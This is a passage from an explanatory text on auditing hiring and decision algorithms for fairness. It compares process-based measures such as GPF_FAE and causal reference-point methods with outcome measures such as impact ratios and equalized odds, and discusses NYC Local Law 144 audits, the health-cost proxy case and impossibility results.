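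The fourth step uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It requires a similarity score for any two lists of attributions. The score is 1 if the lists are identical and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity among the women's lists, plus the average among the men's, minus twice the average similarity between a woman's list and a man's. If these averages are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.75, the result is 0.95 + 0.95 − 1.50 = 0.40. If all three averages were 0.95, the result would be 0.

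To judge whether 0.40 is large, the program repeatedly shuffles all the lists, splits them into two random groups of 100 and recalculates the discrepancy. GPF<sub>FAE</sub> is the p-value, the share of shuffles that give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.40, the value is 0.004. Wang and colleagues count a model as procedurally unfair if its value is 0.05 or less, so they would count this one as unfair.

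### Results on nine datasets

Wang and colleagues tested GPF<sub>FAE</sub> on eight real datasets and one they generated. On each, they trained small neural networks, some of which they had reason to think were fair and others unfair.

| Dataset | Records | Groups differ by | Value for the fair model | Value for the unfair model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Sex | 0.943 | 0.012 |
| Dutch | 60,420 | Sex | 1.000 | 0.000 |
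| LSAT | 20,798 | Race | 0.990 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Race | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| German | 1,000 | Sex | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| KDD | 284,556 | Sex | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Bank | 45,211 | Marital status | 0.994 | 0.001 |
| Default | 30,000 | Sex | 0.993 | 0.000 |
| Synthetic | 10,000 | An artificial label | 1.000 | 0.000 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the measure classifies all 18 models as intended. The strength of this result depends on how the researchers decided which models were fair. For the fair models on real data, they used only features weakly correlated with the group in question. They borrowed the assumption that a model trained on fair features is fair from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues.

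The zeros for the unfair models are weaker evidence than they seem. Wang and colleagues counted a model as unfair only if its attributions showed the sensitive feature pushing the two groups' predictions in opposite directions. They then tested a measure that detects this same property by comparing attributions, so a low value was almost guaranteed.

Another of their experiments avoids this circularity. They took logistic regression models, in which each feature has a single visible weight, and set the weight on the sensitive feature by hand. At a weight of zero, the sensitive feature has no influence. As they increased the weight, GPF<sub>FAE</sub> fell on every dataset. They repeated the experiment with two other attribution methods and got almost the same values. These methods took about a quarter of a second per model, while SHAP took 85 seconds on average. The agreement is reassuring,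 but the results of attribution methods can differ less for a logistic regression than for a neural network.

*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) extends the experiment to negative weights, which favour the disadvantaged group. GPF<sub>FAE</sub> falls with these weights too, even when they oppose a bias in the data. A company that gave disadvantaged applicants extra points would therefore fail the test, as would one that penalised them. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the specification permits such corrections.

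Wang and colleagues also run the test on the attributions of one feature at a time to find the source of a problem. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, the test always flagged sex and "relationship". Flagging "relationship" makes sense because about 11,000 records contain the values "husband" or "wife", which indicate sex. The test also flagged race and weekly working hours in some runs. Removing the flagged features and retraining improved GPF<sub>FAE</sub> on every dataset and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

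### What a high value means

A high p-value means that the test did not detect a difference, but there may still be one, especially if the sample was small. Suppose an auditor has only three matched pairs, and a career break contributes −0.25, −0.24 and −0.23 to the women's scores but −0.05, −0.04 and −0.03 to the men's. The two groups' values don't overlap. There are 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three, and two of them, the actual division and the same one with the groups swapped, give the largest discrepancy. The p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10, which is the lowest possible with three pairs, so this model passes and so would any other.

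If a fourth pair followed the same pattern, the p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.03, and the model would fail. Wang and colleagues observed a similar effect when they varied the number of pairs from 10 to 500. The measure identified their unfair models more reliably with more pairs, and they chose 100 to balance reliability against computing time. But a large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. An auditor who reports GPF<sub>FAE</sub> should also report the number of pairs and the size of the difference.

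The p-value is also not a percentage of fairness. If an auditor drew 100 women and 100 men independently and the model treated the two groups identically, the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and would average about 0.5. The values near 1 in the table arise because matching makes the two groups more alike than two random samples would be.

This helps to explain the 0.525 for the German dataset. Only 200 of its 1,000 records were available for testing, so many people had no close match. When Wang and colleagues searched all 1,000 records, the average distance between matched people fell from 2.772 to 2.331 and the value rose to 0.708, even though the model was the same and no fairer. They recommend choosing pairs from at least 1,000 records, or generating artificial matches if there are too few real ones.

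Wang and colleagues define group procedural fairness in terms of pairs, so that similar people from the two groups should receive similar treatment. But the test uses the pairs only to choose whom to include, and then compares the two groups as wholes, so it can miss unequal treatment within pairs. If a career break lowers the woman's score by 0.30 and the man's by 0.10 in half the pairs, and the reverse happens in the other half, the women's attributions and the men's are the same collection of numbers. The test then detects no difference, although the model treated the two people in every pair differently.

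Someone also has to decide what makes two people similar. If the program matches on career breaks, it compares women who took a year off with men who took a year off. A tool that subtracts 0.25 from everyone who took a break would pass, even if most of those people were women. If the program doesn't match on breaks, it would pair people with different work histories, and the tool might then fail for responding to a real difference between them. Using Euclidean distance still involves a judgement about what matters, because it gives every feature the same importance once they are on a common scale. For a related reason, a model can score close to 1 while its demographic parity gap, the difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions, is well above zero, as *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* found.

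Explanations can also be made to mislead, so an auditor shouldn't treat an attribution as proof of how a model reached its decision.

### Disguised procedural unfairness

Attempts to make a model fairer can create new procedural problems. Developers who want to remove the influence of sex on a prediction often retrain the model under a mathematical constraint. The new model satisfies the constraint, but retraining may also have changed how it treats information that nobody objected to. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* calls this change "disguised procedural unfairness". The term also covers failing to arrange the process to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

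The paper illustrates the problem with a linear causal model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus some random noise. There is a protected feature A, a background feature C, two intermediate features M and L, and an outcome Y. Suppose we object to the direct influence of A on Y and to any influence that passes through M, but not to the influence of C. The objectionable effect is

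*a* + *b*(*c* + *de*)

where *a* is the direct effect of A on Y, *b* is the effect of A on M, *c* is the effect of M on Y, *d* is the effect of L on Y and *e* is the effect of M on L. One existing method requires both *a* and the sum in brackets to be zero. Another keeps the whole expression close to zero, which a developer can achieve by setting *a* and *b* to zero.

Both methods deal with the objectionable effect, but they also alter a link that the researchers had classified as neutral. When the researchers fitted models under these constraints, the weight on the link from C to Y moved away from its true value, by different amounts depending on the constraint. A link that is unobjectionable at its original strength may not be at another, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one altered version to another.

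A simpler case shows how a neutral weight can change. Suppose a hiring tool predicts performance by adding 2 points for each year of experience and 1 point for each £1,000 of previous salary. Previous salaries rise by £3,000 on average for each year of experience, and women earn less than men with the same experience. Experience doesn't differ by sex. The company decides that salary brings past pay discrimination into the score, so it removes salary and retrains the tool on the same performance data, again without sex as an input.

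Experience now also serves as a proxy for salary, so its weight rises from 2 to 2 + 1 × 3 = 5. An applicant who changed careers late and has ten years less experience than a rival with the same previous salary used to be 20 points behind and is now 50 points behind. The company wanted to stop using salary, but it unintentionally made experience count two and a half times as much. An auditor who checked only that salary had been removed would miss this change.

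The paper's remedy is to train the model without any fairness constraint and change its inputs when it makes predictions. For each objectionable link, the developer replaces the person's own value with a fixed one, called a reference point. The hiring company could keep both original weights and enter £40,000 as every applicant's previous salary. Everyone would then get the same 40 points for salary, and experience would still be worth 2 points a year. In a linear model, the developer could get much the same result by deleting the salary term after training. The method changes the inputs instead because in a neural network there is no principled way to separate the objectionable parameters from the neutral ones.

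The paper applies Rawls's pure procedural justice by treating automated decision-making as a small-scale version of a social institution, and it takes two requirements from him. The first is fair equality of opportunity: people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, regardless of arbitrary circumstances. Unplanned changes to neutral links violate this requirement. The second is the difference principle, under which inequalities must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The developer satisfies it by choosing the reference points that give the least advantaged the best average predicted outcome.

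This choice makes the method less purely procedural than it first appears. According to the paper, the two requirements are demands on the data-generating process, not separate criteria for a fair result. But to verify the reference points, an auditor would have to calculate predicted outcomes for a particular group and check that no other choice would have improved them. Confirming that the developer carried out a specified optimisation would be a process audit, but the specification itself refers to results.

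In an experiment on the Adult dataset with women as the least advantaged group, the researchers treated the links from sex to income and from marital status to income as objectionable. For everyone, the optimisation set the value to "female" on the first link and "married" on the second. Predictions of an income above $50,000, which the paper counts as approvals, rose by about 45 percentage points among women who earned that much. Incorrect predictions of an income above $50,000 also rose, by about 39 points among women who didn't earn that much and 32 points among men who didn't. A lender that used the model to estimate applicants' income might reasonably object to these errors, even if it accepted that the procedure was fair.

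Someone must first draw the causal diagram and decide which links are objectionable. According to the paper, the method may fail if there are too few observed variables or too little guidance about what is objectionable, and it doesn't apply directly to systems with feedback loops. If two auditors drew different diagrams for the same hiring tool, one could classify a change as a correction and the other could classify it as disguised unfairness. Publishing the diagram before training would at least give them a common specification to check the tool against.

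### Reasons written by a language model

These methods suit models that take a table of features, such as years of experience and test scores. A language model that screens applications reads whole documents, so there may be no agreed list of features to survey people about or compare. The model can write out its reasoning before it gives an answer, and an auditor might use this text as a record of how the model decided, but it may not be accurate.

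A model's explanation of its answer is also an output of the model, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the factors mentioned in the explanation determined the answer. A cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote the explanation wouldn't provide this evidence, because a model can produce an inaccurate explanation while running as specified.

An auditor can test the model's explanations by changing a single detail of the input. For example, the auditor could submit the same application under the names Anna and Ben, repeating each many times because the model's answers vary randomly. If the model recommends Ben much more often, but every explanation mentions only experience and test scores, the explanations have left out something that affected the result. The auditor can establish this without knowing what the right recommendation was.

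A negative result is harder to interpret. If the recommendations don't change, the auditor learns that the name made little difference to this application. The written reasons could still omit another influence, such as the applicant's school or the document's layout. The test can expose an omission only if the auditor thinks to check for that influence.

### The institution around the model

Even if the hiring tool did well on every measure described so far, Anna could still receive an automatic rejection with no reasons, nobody to appeal to and no way to correct a mistake in her file. This gap underlies Xiang and Raji's criticism of the approval measure of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. They objected that procedural justice in law concerns the institution around a model.

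Under US discrimination law, a claim of disparate treatment depends on whether somebody acted with discriminatory intent, and Xiang and Raji argue that an algorithm can't have intentions. An attribution may indicate that Anna's sex lowered her score by 0.05, but a court deciding the claim would also want to know who chose the inputs, what they knew about the effect and what they did when they found out.

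*Ricci v. DeStefano* was a US Supreme Court case about firefighters in New Haven. The city held a promotion process, discovered that it would promote white and Hispanic firefighters but no black ones, and threw out the results. The Court decided that throwing them out was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis for thinking it would otherwise have been liable for the unequal outcome. On one reading, it mattered a great deal that many firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the test, a fact that no analysis of how the test produced its scores would have revealed.

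The measures are still useful despite this objection. Xiang and Raji themselves note that discrimination is, in theory, easier to measure in an algorithm than in people. If Anna did have a right of appeal, the comparison with Ben would be good evidence for her, and a company that ran such comparisons regularly could cite them as part of its due diligence. But a good score shouldn't be treated as a substitute for the appeal. In *The Fairness Field Guide*, Carey and Wu (2022) similarly warn that choosing any fairness metric without considering philosophy, sociology and law is a purely technical exercise, and leaves out effects on society that may appear once the system is in use.

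Some researchers have built procedural protections into the system that people use. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) used theories of procedural justice to design an interface around two of its elements, transparency and control over the outcome. To audit a hiring tool with these protections, an auditor would have to check that applicants received an explanation they could understand, that they could challenge the result, and that a successful challenge changed the decision.

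## How does an outcome audit score results, and where does its standard come from?

An outcome audit of the hiring tool would look at which applicants got through, not at how the tool reached its decisions. The auditor works in five steps.

1. Choose the outcome to count, such as an interview, a job offer or a good performance review.
2. Choose the standard, which states what a right or fair result would be. For example, women and men should get interviews at the same rate.
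3. Sample decisions, either from the company's records or by running the tool on test cases.
4. Compute a score that measures how far the decisions depart from the standard.
5. Compare the score with a threshold, which sets how large a departure is acceptable.

Sampling and arithmetic are technical work, but the outcome, the standard and the threshold are choices, and each can change the verdict.

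### Four common measures

Suppose a company hires all 200 applicants for a trial year. It records which applicants the tool would have forwarded to a recruiter. At the end of the year, managers rate each person's work as good or poor.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Rated good | 60 | 40 |
| Rated good and forwarded | 45 | 30 |
| Rated poor and forwarded | 10 | 6 |
| All forwarded | 55 | 36 |

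The managers' ratings serve as true labels, meaning records of what the tool was trying to predict. Write Ŷ = 1 if the tool forwards a person, Y = 1 if the person's label is "good", and A for the person's group. The auditor needs three rates for each group:

- The selection rate, *s* = P(Ŷ = 1 | A), is the share of the whole group that the tool forwards. It is 55 percent for men and 36 percent for women.
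- The true positive rate, *t* = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A), is the share of the good workers that the tool forwards. It is 45/60 = 75 percent for men and 30/40 = 75 percent for women.
- The false positive rate, *f* = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A), is the share of the poor workers that the tool forwards. It is 10/40 = 25 percent for men and 6/60 = 10 percent for women.

Four common measures use these rates.

| Measure | Formula | Needs true labels? | Result for the hiring tool |
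|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | The absolute difference between *s* for women and *s* for men; zero means parity | No | 55 − 36 = 19 percentage points |
| Impact ratio | *s* for one group ÷ *s* for the group with the highest rate | No | 36 ÷ 55 = 0.65 |
| Equal opportunity | *t* for women = *t* for men | Yes | Met: 75% and 75% |
| Equalized odds | *t* for women = *t* for men, and *f* for women = *f* for men | Yes | Not met: *f* is 10% and 25% |

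The tool therefore meets one standard and fails another on the same 200 decisions.

Few companies would run such a trial. Normally, a company doesn't learn how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a bank doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. The demographic parity gap and the impact ratio avoid this problem because they need only the decisions and each person's group. But they don't show whether a tool overlooks good applicants or correctly identifies poor ones.

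American auditors often compare the impact ratio with 0.8. This threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces many workplace discrimination laws. Under the rule, the agency generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group rate as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring tool's ratio of 0.65 is below the threshold, and the tool would have to forward 44 women instead of 36 to reach 0.8. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and the agency calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

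A disparity can also look large as a ratio and small as a gap, or the reverse. If an employer selects 2 percent of men and 1 percent of women, the impact ratio is 0.5 but the gap is only one percentage point. If it selects 90 percent of men and 75 percent of women, the ratio is 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the gap is 15 points.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has a yearly bias audit and they publish a summary of the results. If the tool selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample, and uses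 this "scoring rate" in place of the selection rate.

In a worked example from the city's rules, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 percent) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 percent). White applicants have the highest selection rate of any group, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7 = 0.84, which is above 0.8.

Only one ratio in the example falls below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, a rate 0.789 times that of white men. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules allow an auditor to leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and these 17 women make up less than 1 percent. The auditor would still have to justify the exclusion and publish the group's size and selection rate. The exception has a statistical basis, because ratios for tiny groups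 are unstable, but it also lets the smallest groups drop out of the comparison.

Local Law 144 sets no threshold for a bad result. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25 percent of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 percent of Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. According to the City of New York's guidance, the law requires no specific action in response to audit results. An employer could publish the 0.33 and keep using the tool without violating the law, although it might violate other laws against discrimination. By contrast, an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 makes it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

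The required calculations also omit true labels, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool selects people who can do the job. The auditor doesn't have to compare results by age, disability or pregnancy either.

For tools that give scores, the audit uses the median as its cutoff, which may be far from the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, and the published audit would contain only that ratio. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16 percent for men and 4 percent for women, and the ratio is 0.25.

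### Compliance and enforcement

Outsiders have found it hard to learn even how many employers comply. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that took hundreds of hours and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants.

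The gap doesn't prove that the other companies broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Wright and colleagues, whose earlier search Gerchick and colleagues summarise, call the result "null compliance", meaning that when an employer publishes no audit, an outsider can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or concluded that it didn't apply.

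The two searches also give different impressions of the results. Wright and colleagues found that 96 percent of the 386 impact ratios they collected were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent of their audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a single audit can contain more than twenty ratios, some for very small groups, and one low ratio puts it in the 53 percent. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many tools discriminate.

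Missing data add more uncertainty. In 83 percent of the audits Gerchick and colleagues examined, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the city forbids auditors to infer it. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. If a tool is known to have selected *k* of *n* people in the group, and *x* people have missing data, the group's true selection rate lies between *k*/(*n* + *x*) and (*k* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

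The same method works on the city's own example, which leaves out 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be from 170/640 = 26.6 percent to 420/640 = 65.6 percent, depending on how many of the 250 were selected. Dividing these rates by the white applicants' 51.7 percent gives impact ratios of 0.51 and 1.27, so Black applicants could be at a large disadvantage or an advantage despite the reported ratio of 0.84.

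Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for real audits where possible and found that 70 percent of these audits' impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 percent.

Some audits contain little information about real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data if there are too few real decisions, and 16 percent of the reports relied on it. In at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results would not show how the tool treats anyone. Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may therefore publish an audit that includes very few of its own decisions, or none if it hasn't used the tool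 before.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Its staff reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential instances among the same companies.

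The comptroller's review included a process audit of the department. When judging possible violations, the department's staff neither used their formal "Enforcement Workbook" nor consulted the city's technology office, though both were available. According to DLA Piper, the department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It has since gained more technical staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases.

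Better enforcement could produce more audits and more accurate ones. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. But the department can fine an employer only for failing to commission the audit, publish the summary or notify applicants, not for a bad result.

### Cost or health need

An auditor can have complete data and calculate everything correctly but still reach the wrong verdict by choosing the wrong standard. The best-known example involves a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to decide which patients should receive additional care. The algorithm had been in use since at least 2013 when Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of it in *Science* in 2019.

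The algorithm gave each patient a risk score that predicted future health care costs rather than medical need. This mattered, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) explain in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, because health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Selecting patients by a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen for additional care from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

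An audit's verdict can change with its standard even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per illness on white patients and $1,500 on Black patients, and an algorithm predicts that one patient from each group will cost $6,000. The white patient has three illnesses, the Black patient has four, and both do cost $6,000. An auditor who uses cost as the standard will find that both predictions were correct. An auditor who uses illness as the standard will find that the Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

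Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They argue that auditors should record who chose the system's objective, what alternatives that person considered, and why any proxy, such as cost, represents the underlying goal. They agree that auditors shouldn't replace legislators or courts, but argue that an AI system's objective is already a policy choice, and that treating it as a technical specification only protects it from scrutiny. This seems right, since an auditor can report that "cost" and "need" would produce different verdicts without having the authority to change the objective.

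Illness is a better standard than cost for this purpose, but a count of recorded illnesses can still understate need because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions.

### Recorded labels and deserved results

Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare people who have the same true label, but "true" here only means recorded in the data, so the problem with undiagnosed illness can arise with other labels too. Cangiotti and Loi distinguish the observed ground truth, which is what somebody recorded, from the moral ground truth, which is what justifies treating people differently. In criminal justice, the observed ground truth may be whether the police arrested someone, while the moral ground truth is whether that person committed the crime. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more arrests for the same amount of crime.

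The hiring tool appeared to meet the equal opportunity standard because it forwarded 75 percent of the men and 75 percent of the women whom managers rated good. Suppose the managers rated the men fairly, but 20 of the 60 women they rated poor had done good work. The tool forwarded only 2 of these 20.

| | Men | Women, by managers' ratings | Women, by actual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers | 60 | 40 | 60 |
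| Good workers forwarded | 45 | 30 | 32 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% | 53% |

The audit reports no gap, but the real gap is about 22 percentage points. The auditor can't discover this from the dataset, because the ratings are its only record of how well anyone worked. The mistake is easy to make in practice. If the vendor trained the tool on ratings by the same managers, the tool will tend to reject the women they underrate, so its errors will look like accurate predictions.

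An auditor could look for other evidence, such as sales figures or customer reviews. These are also labels and could have their own biases, but agreement between several independent records would give some reason for confidence. The impact ratio doesn't depend on labels and would have raised a warning in this case, but it would have raised the same warning if the managers' ratings had been correct.

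### Standards that conflict

Even with better labels, an auditor would still have to choose a measure, because a tool often can't satisfy all of them at once. If the managers' ratings are accurate and the vendor retrains the hiring tool to forward only 4 of the 40 men rated poor instead of 10, the false positive rate becomes 10 percent for both sexes. The true positive rate is still 75 percent for both, so the tool meets equalized odds exactly.

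It now forwards 49 men and 36 women, for an impact ratio of 36/49 = 0.73, so it still fails the four-fifths rule. It also fails another common standard, predictive parity, which requires a positive decision to be equally reliable for both groups. Of the people it forwards, 45 of the 49 men (92 percent) are good workers, but only 30 of the 36 women (83 percent) are.

The vendor can't fix this by working harder, as some algebra shows. Let *b* be a group's base rate, the share of the group that is good: 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. The selection rate is then

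*s* = *f* + *b*(*t* − *f*)

This gives 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.49 for men and 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.36 for women. When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, the selection rates can be equal only if *t* = *f*. But a tool with *t* = *f* forwards good and poor workers at the same rate, so it does no better than choosing at random.

Predictive parity has a similar problem. The share of forwarded people who are good is

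*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If the groups have the same *t* and *f* but different base rates, and the tool forwards at least some good workers, this share can be equal only if *f* = 0, meaning the tool never forwards a poor worker. So when base rates differ, a tool that forwards some good workers and some poor ones can't satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity.

*Measuring the right thing* concludes that it is impossible in virtually all cases to optimise every fairness measure at once, citing one of the best-known results of this kind, published by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan in 2016. Developers sometimes respond by publishing a long list of measures. This gives readers more information, but to judge whether the results are acceptable, somebody still has to decide which measure matters most.

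The choice of groups creates a separate conflict. Cangiotti and Loi define a procedure as group-fair if people who deserve the same result have the same chance of getting it, whatever morally arbitrary group they belong to. They prove that a procedure can guarantee this for every possible group only if it makes no mistakes, involves chance, or treats everyone alike, for example by convicting all defendants.

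The court that convicts defendants when their files have a prime number of characters illustrates the theorem. All innocent defendants deserve acquittal, and the length of a file has nothing to do with what a defendant deserves, so the court is unfair to the group whose files have a prime number of characters. Any deterministic procedure that makes mistakes has some set of facts that plays the same role as file length, although the facts may be too complicated for anyone to describe.

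The theorem rules out a general finding that an imperfect, deterministic tool is "fair to all groups". An auditor can only report on particular groups, such as the sexes and races in New York's law, and needs a reason for choosing them. No auditor would investigate the length of court files, for example, for its own sake.

### Justifying a standard

One way to choose between measures is to look at what happens to people afterwards. *Measuring the right thing* describes simulations of bank lending by Liu and colleagues. When the bank had to approve loans at equal rates across groups, a rule called demographic parity, it gave many loans to people in a disadvantaged group who couldn't repay them. Defaulting damaged their finances, and in a substantial number of the simulations this harm outweighed the benefit of wider access to credit. When the bank had to equalise false positive rates instead,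 the disparity in defaults didn't occur. For this kind of lending, these results are a good argument against demographic parity.

The argument may not apply elsewhere, because an unaffordable loan can take years to recover from, while an unsuccessful job interview only takes up an applicant's afternoon. *Measuring the right thing* therefore recommends that the auditor first decide what fairness is supposed to achieve in the setting, such as equitable access to treatment in health care, and then look for a measurable quantity that captures it. Someone who had followed this method with the health-risk algorithm would have had to explain why spending was a good measure of equitable access, and would probably have struggled.

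An auditor can state all of these standards without mentioning how the hiring tool works, but that doesn't make any of them a test of whether a result is right or fair. Someone who thinks a result is fair when the best applicants get interviews could agree that the impact ratio is 0.65 and still deny that it shows any unfairness.

Companies can take advantage of such disagreements. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or models that produce the most favourable numbers. The company with the hiring tool could do something similar with standards by calculating all four measures and publishing only the perfect score for equal opportunity, which would still be accurate. An outcome audit is only as well founded as the argument that its standard identifies right or fair results, and that argument is more credible if someone makes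 it before seeing the scores.

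## Which faults does each kind of audit find, and which does it miss?

Suppose a college announces that it will admit every applicant who scores at least 70 on a test. It receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B, and 60 people from A and 40 from B reach the cutoff. A process auditor compares the scores with the decisions and passes the college because it applied its rule to all 200 applicants. An outcome auditor whose standard is equal admission rates fails it because the rates are 60% and 40%, a demographic parity gap of 0.20.

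The college then admits 20 more people from group B because of their group, all with scores between 60 and 69. It had rejected people from group A with the same scores. Both groups now have an admission rate of 60 percent, so the gap is zero, but the process auditor finds 20 admissions that broke the rule. Both verdicts have reversed, although only 20 of the 200 decisions have changed.

| | Outcome audit passes | Outcome audit fails |
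|---|---|---|
| **Process audit passes** | The college follows its rule and happens to admit 50 from each group | The college follows its rule and admits 60 from A and 40 from B |
| **Process audit fails** | The college breaks its rule for 20 people from B and admits 60 from each group | The college breaks its rule for 20 people from A and admits 80 from A and 40 from B |

The verdicts also depend on what each auditor checks. If the college had announced separate cutoffs of 70 for group A and 60 for group B, it would have followed its rule but still failed a process audit that required equal treatment of equal scores. Neither auditor checked whether the admitted students can do the coursework, which would require a different outcome standard.

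### Experiments with biased data and biased models

*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* describes models that fall into each of the four combinations. The researchers trained small neural networks on one artificial dataset and six real ones, and varied whether the data favoured one group and whether the model's decision process did.

To make the process fair, training included a penalty that grew when the reasons for the model's decisions differed between similar people from the two groups. To make it unfair, training rewarded those differences instead. GPF<sub>FAE</sub> measures the fairness of the process by comparing feature attributions for matched people, and is close to zero when the two groups' attributions clearly differ. It was at least 0.884 for every model with a fair process and at most 0.047 for every model with an unfair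 one.

The table gives each model's demographic parity gap. Where it lists two gaps, the researchers built the unbiased data in two ways.

| Dataset | Unbiased data, fair process | Biased data, fair process | Unbiased data, unfair process | Biased data, unfair process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.018 | 0.055 | 0.360 and 0.375 | 0.178 |
| Bank | 0.003 | 0.069 | 0.450 and 0.284 | 0.203 |
| COMPAS | 0.053 | 0.261 | 0.319 and 0.328 | 0.284 |
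| Default | 0.007 | 0.058 | 0.204 and 0.466 | 0.146 |
| KDD | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.249 and 0.206 | 0.170 |
| LSAT | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.439 and 0.438 | 0.255 |
| Synthetic | 0.012 | 0.222 | 0.124 | 0.342 |

In a companion paper, Wang and colleagues count a model as procedurally fair if its GPF<sub>FAE</sub> is above 0.05, and as fair in its outcomes if the gap is below 0.10. By those thresholds, the two audits agree on 32 of the 34 models in the table. The exceptions are the COMPAS model and the synthetic model that combine biased data with a fair process. The COMPAS model passed the process audit with a score of 0.982 but failed the outcome audit with a gap of 0.261.

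The high rate of agreement doesn't mean that one audit can usually replace the other, because the researchers deliberately made the processes very fair or very unfair. Some of the combinations were also hard to create. To make unbiased versions of the six real datasets, the researchers used a method that removes information about people's groups. Models trained on these versions stayed fair even when rewarded for unfairness, so the researchers had to add group membership back, using either people's real group or a randomly assigned label. Three of the original datasets (Bank, Default and KDD) had gaps below 0.10, so the researchers resampled them to make them more biased.

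The researchers conclude that an unfair process affects outcomes more than biased data does. The table is weak evidence for this, since it doesn't compare equal amounts of the two. On all six real datasets, an unfair process produced a larger gap with unbiased data than with biased data. If the columns measured equal amounts of unfairness, adding a bias in the same direction should have increased the gap. The experiments show that each source can produce unequal outcomes by itself, but not how often either one does so in systems that companies use.

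### Unequal results from a fair process

Wang and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in their companion paper. The models they built to be fair on the COMPAS and Dutch datasets had perfect process scores but gaps of 0.182 and 0.140.

Whether the Dutch model fails depends partly on which outcome measure the auditor uses. It fails demographic parity and narrowly fails equal opportunity, with a difference of 0.102 in true positive rates, but it passes equalized odds at 0.051. The model for the artificial dataset passes demographic parity at 0.015 but fails equalized odds at 0.119.

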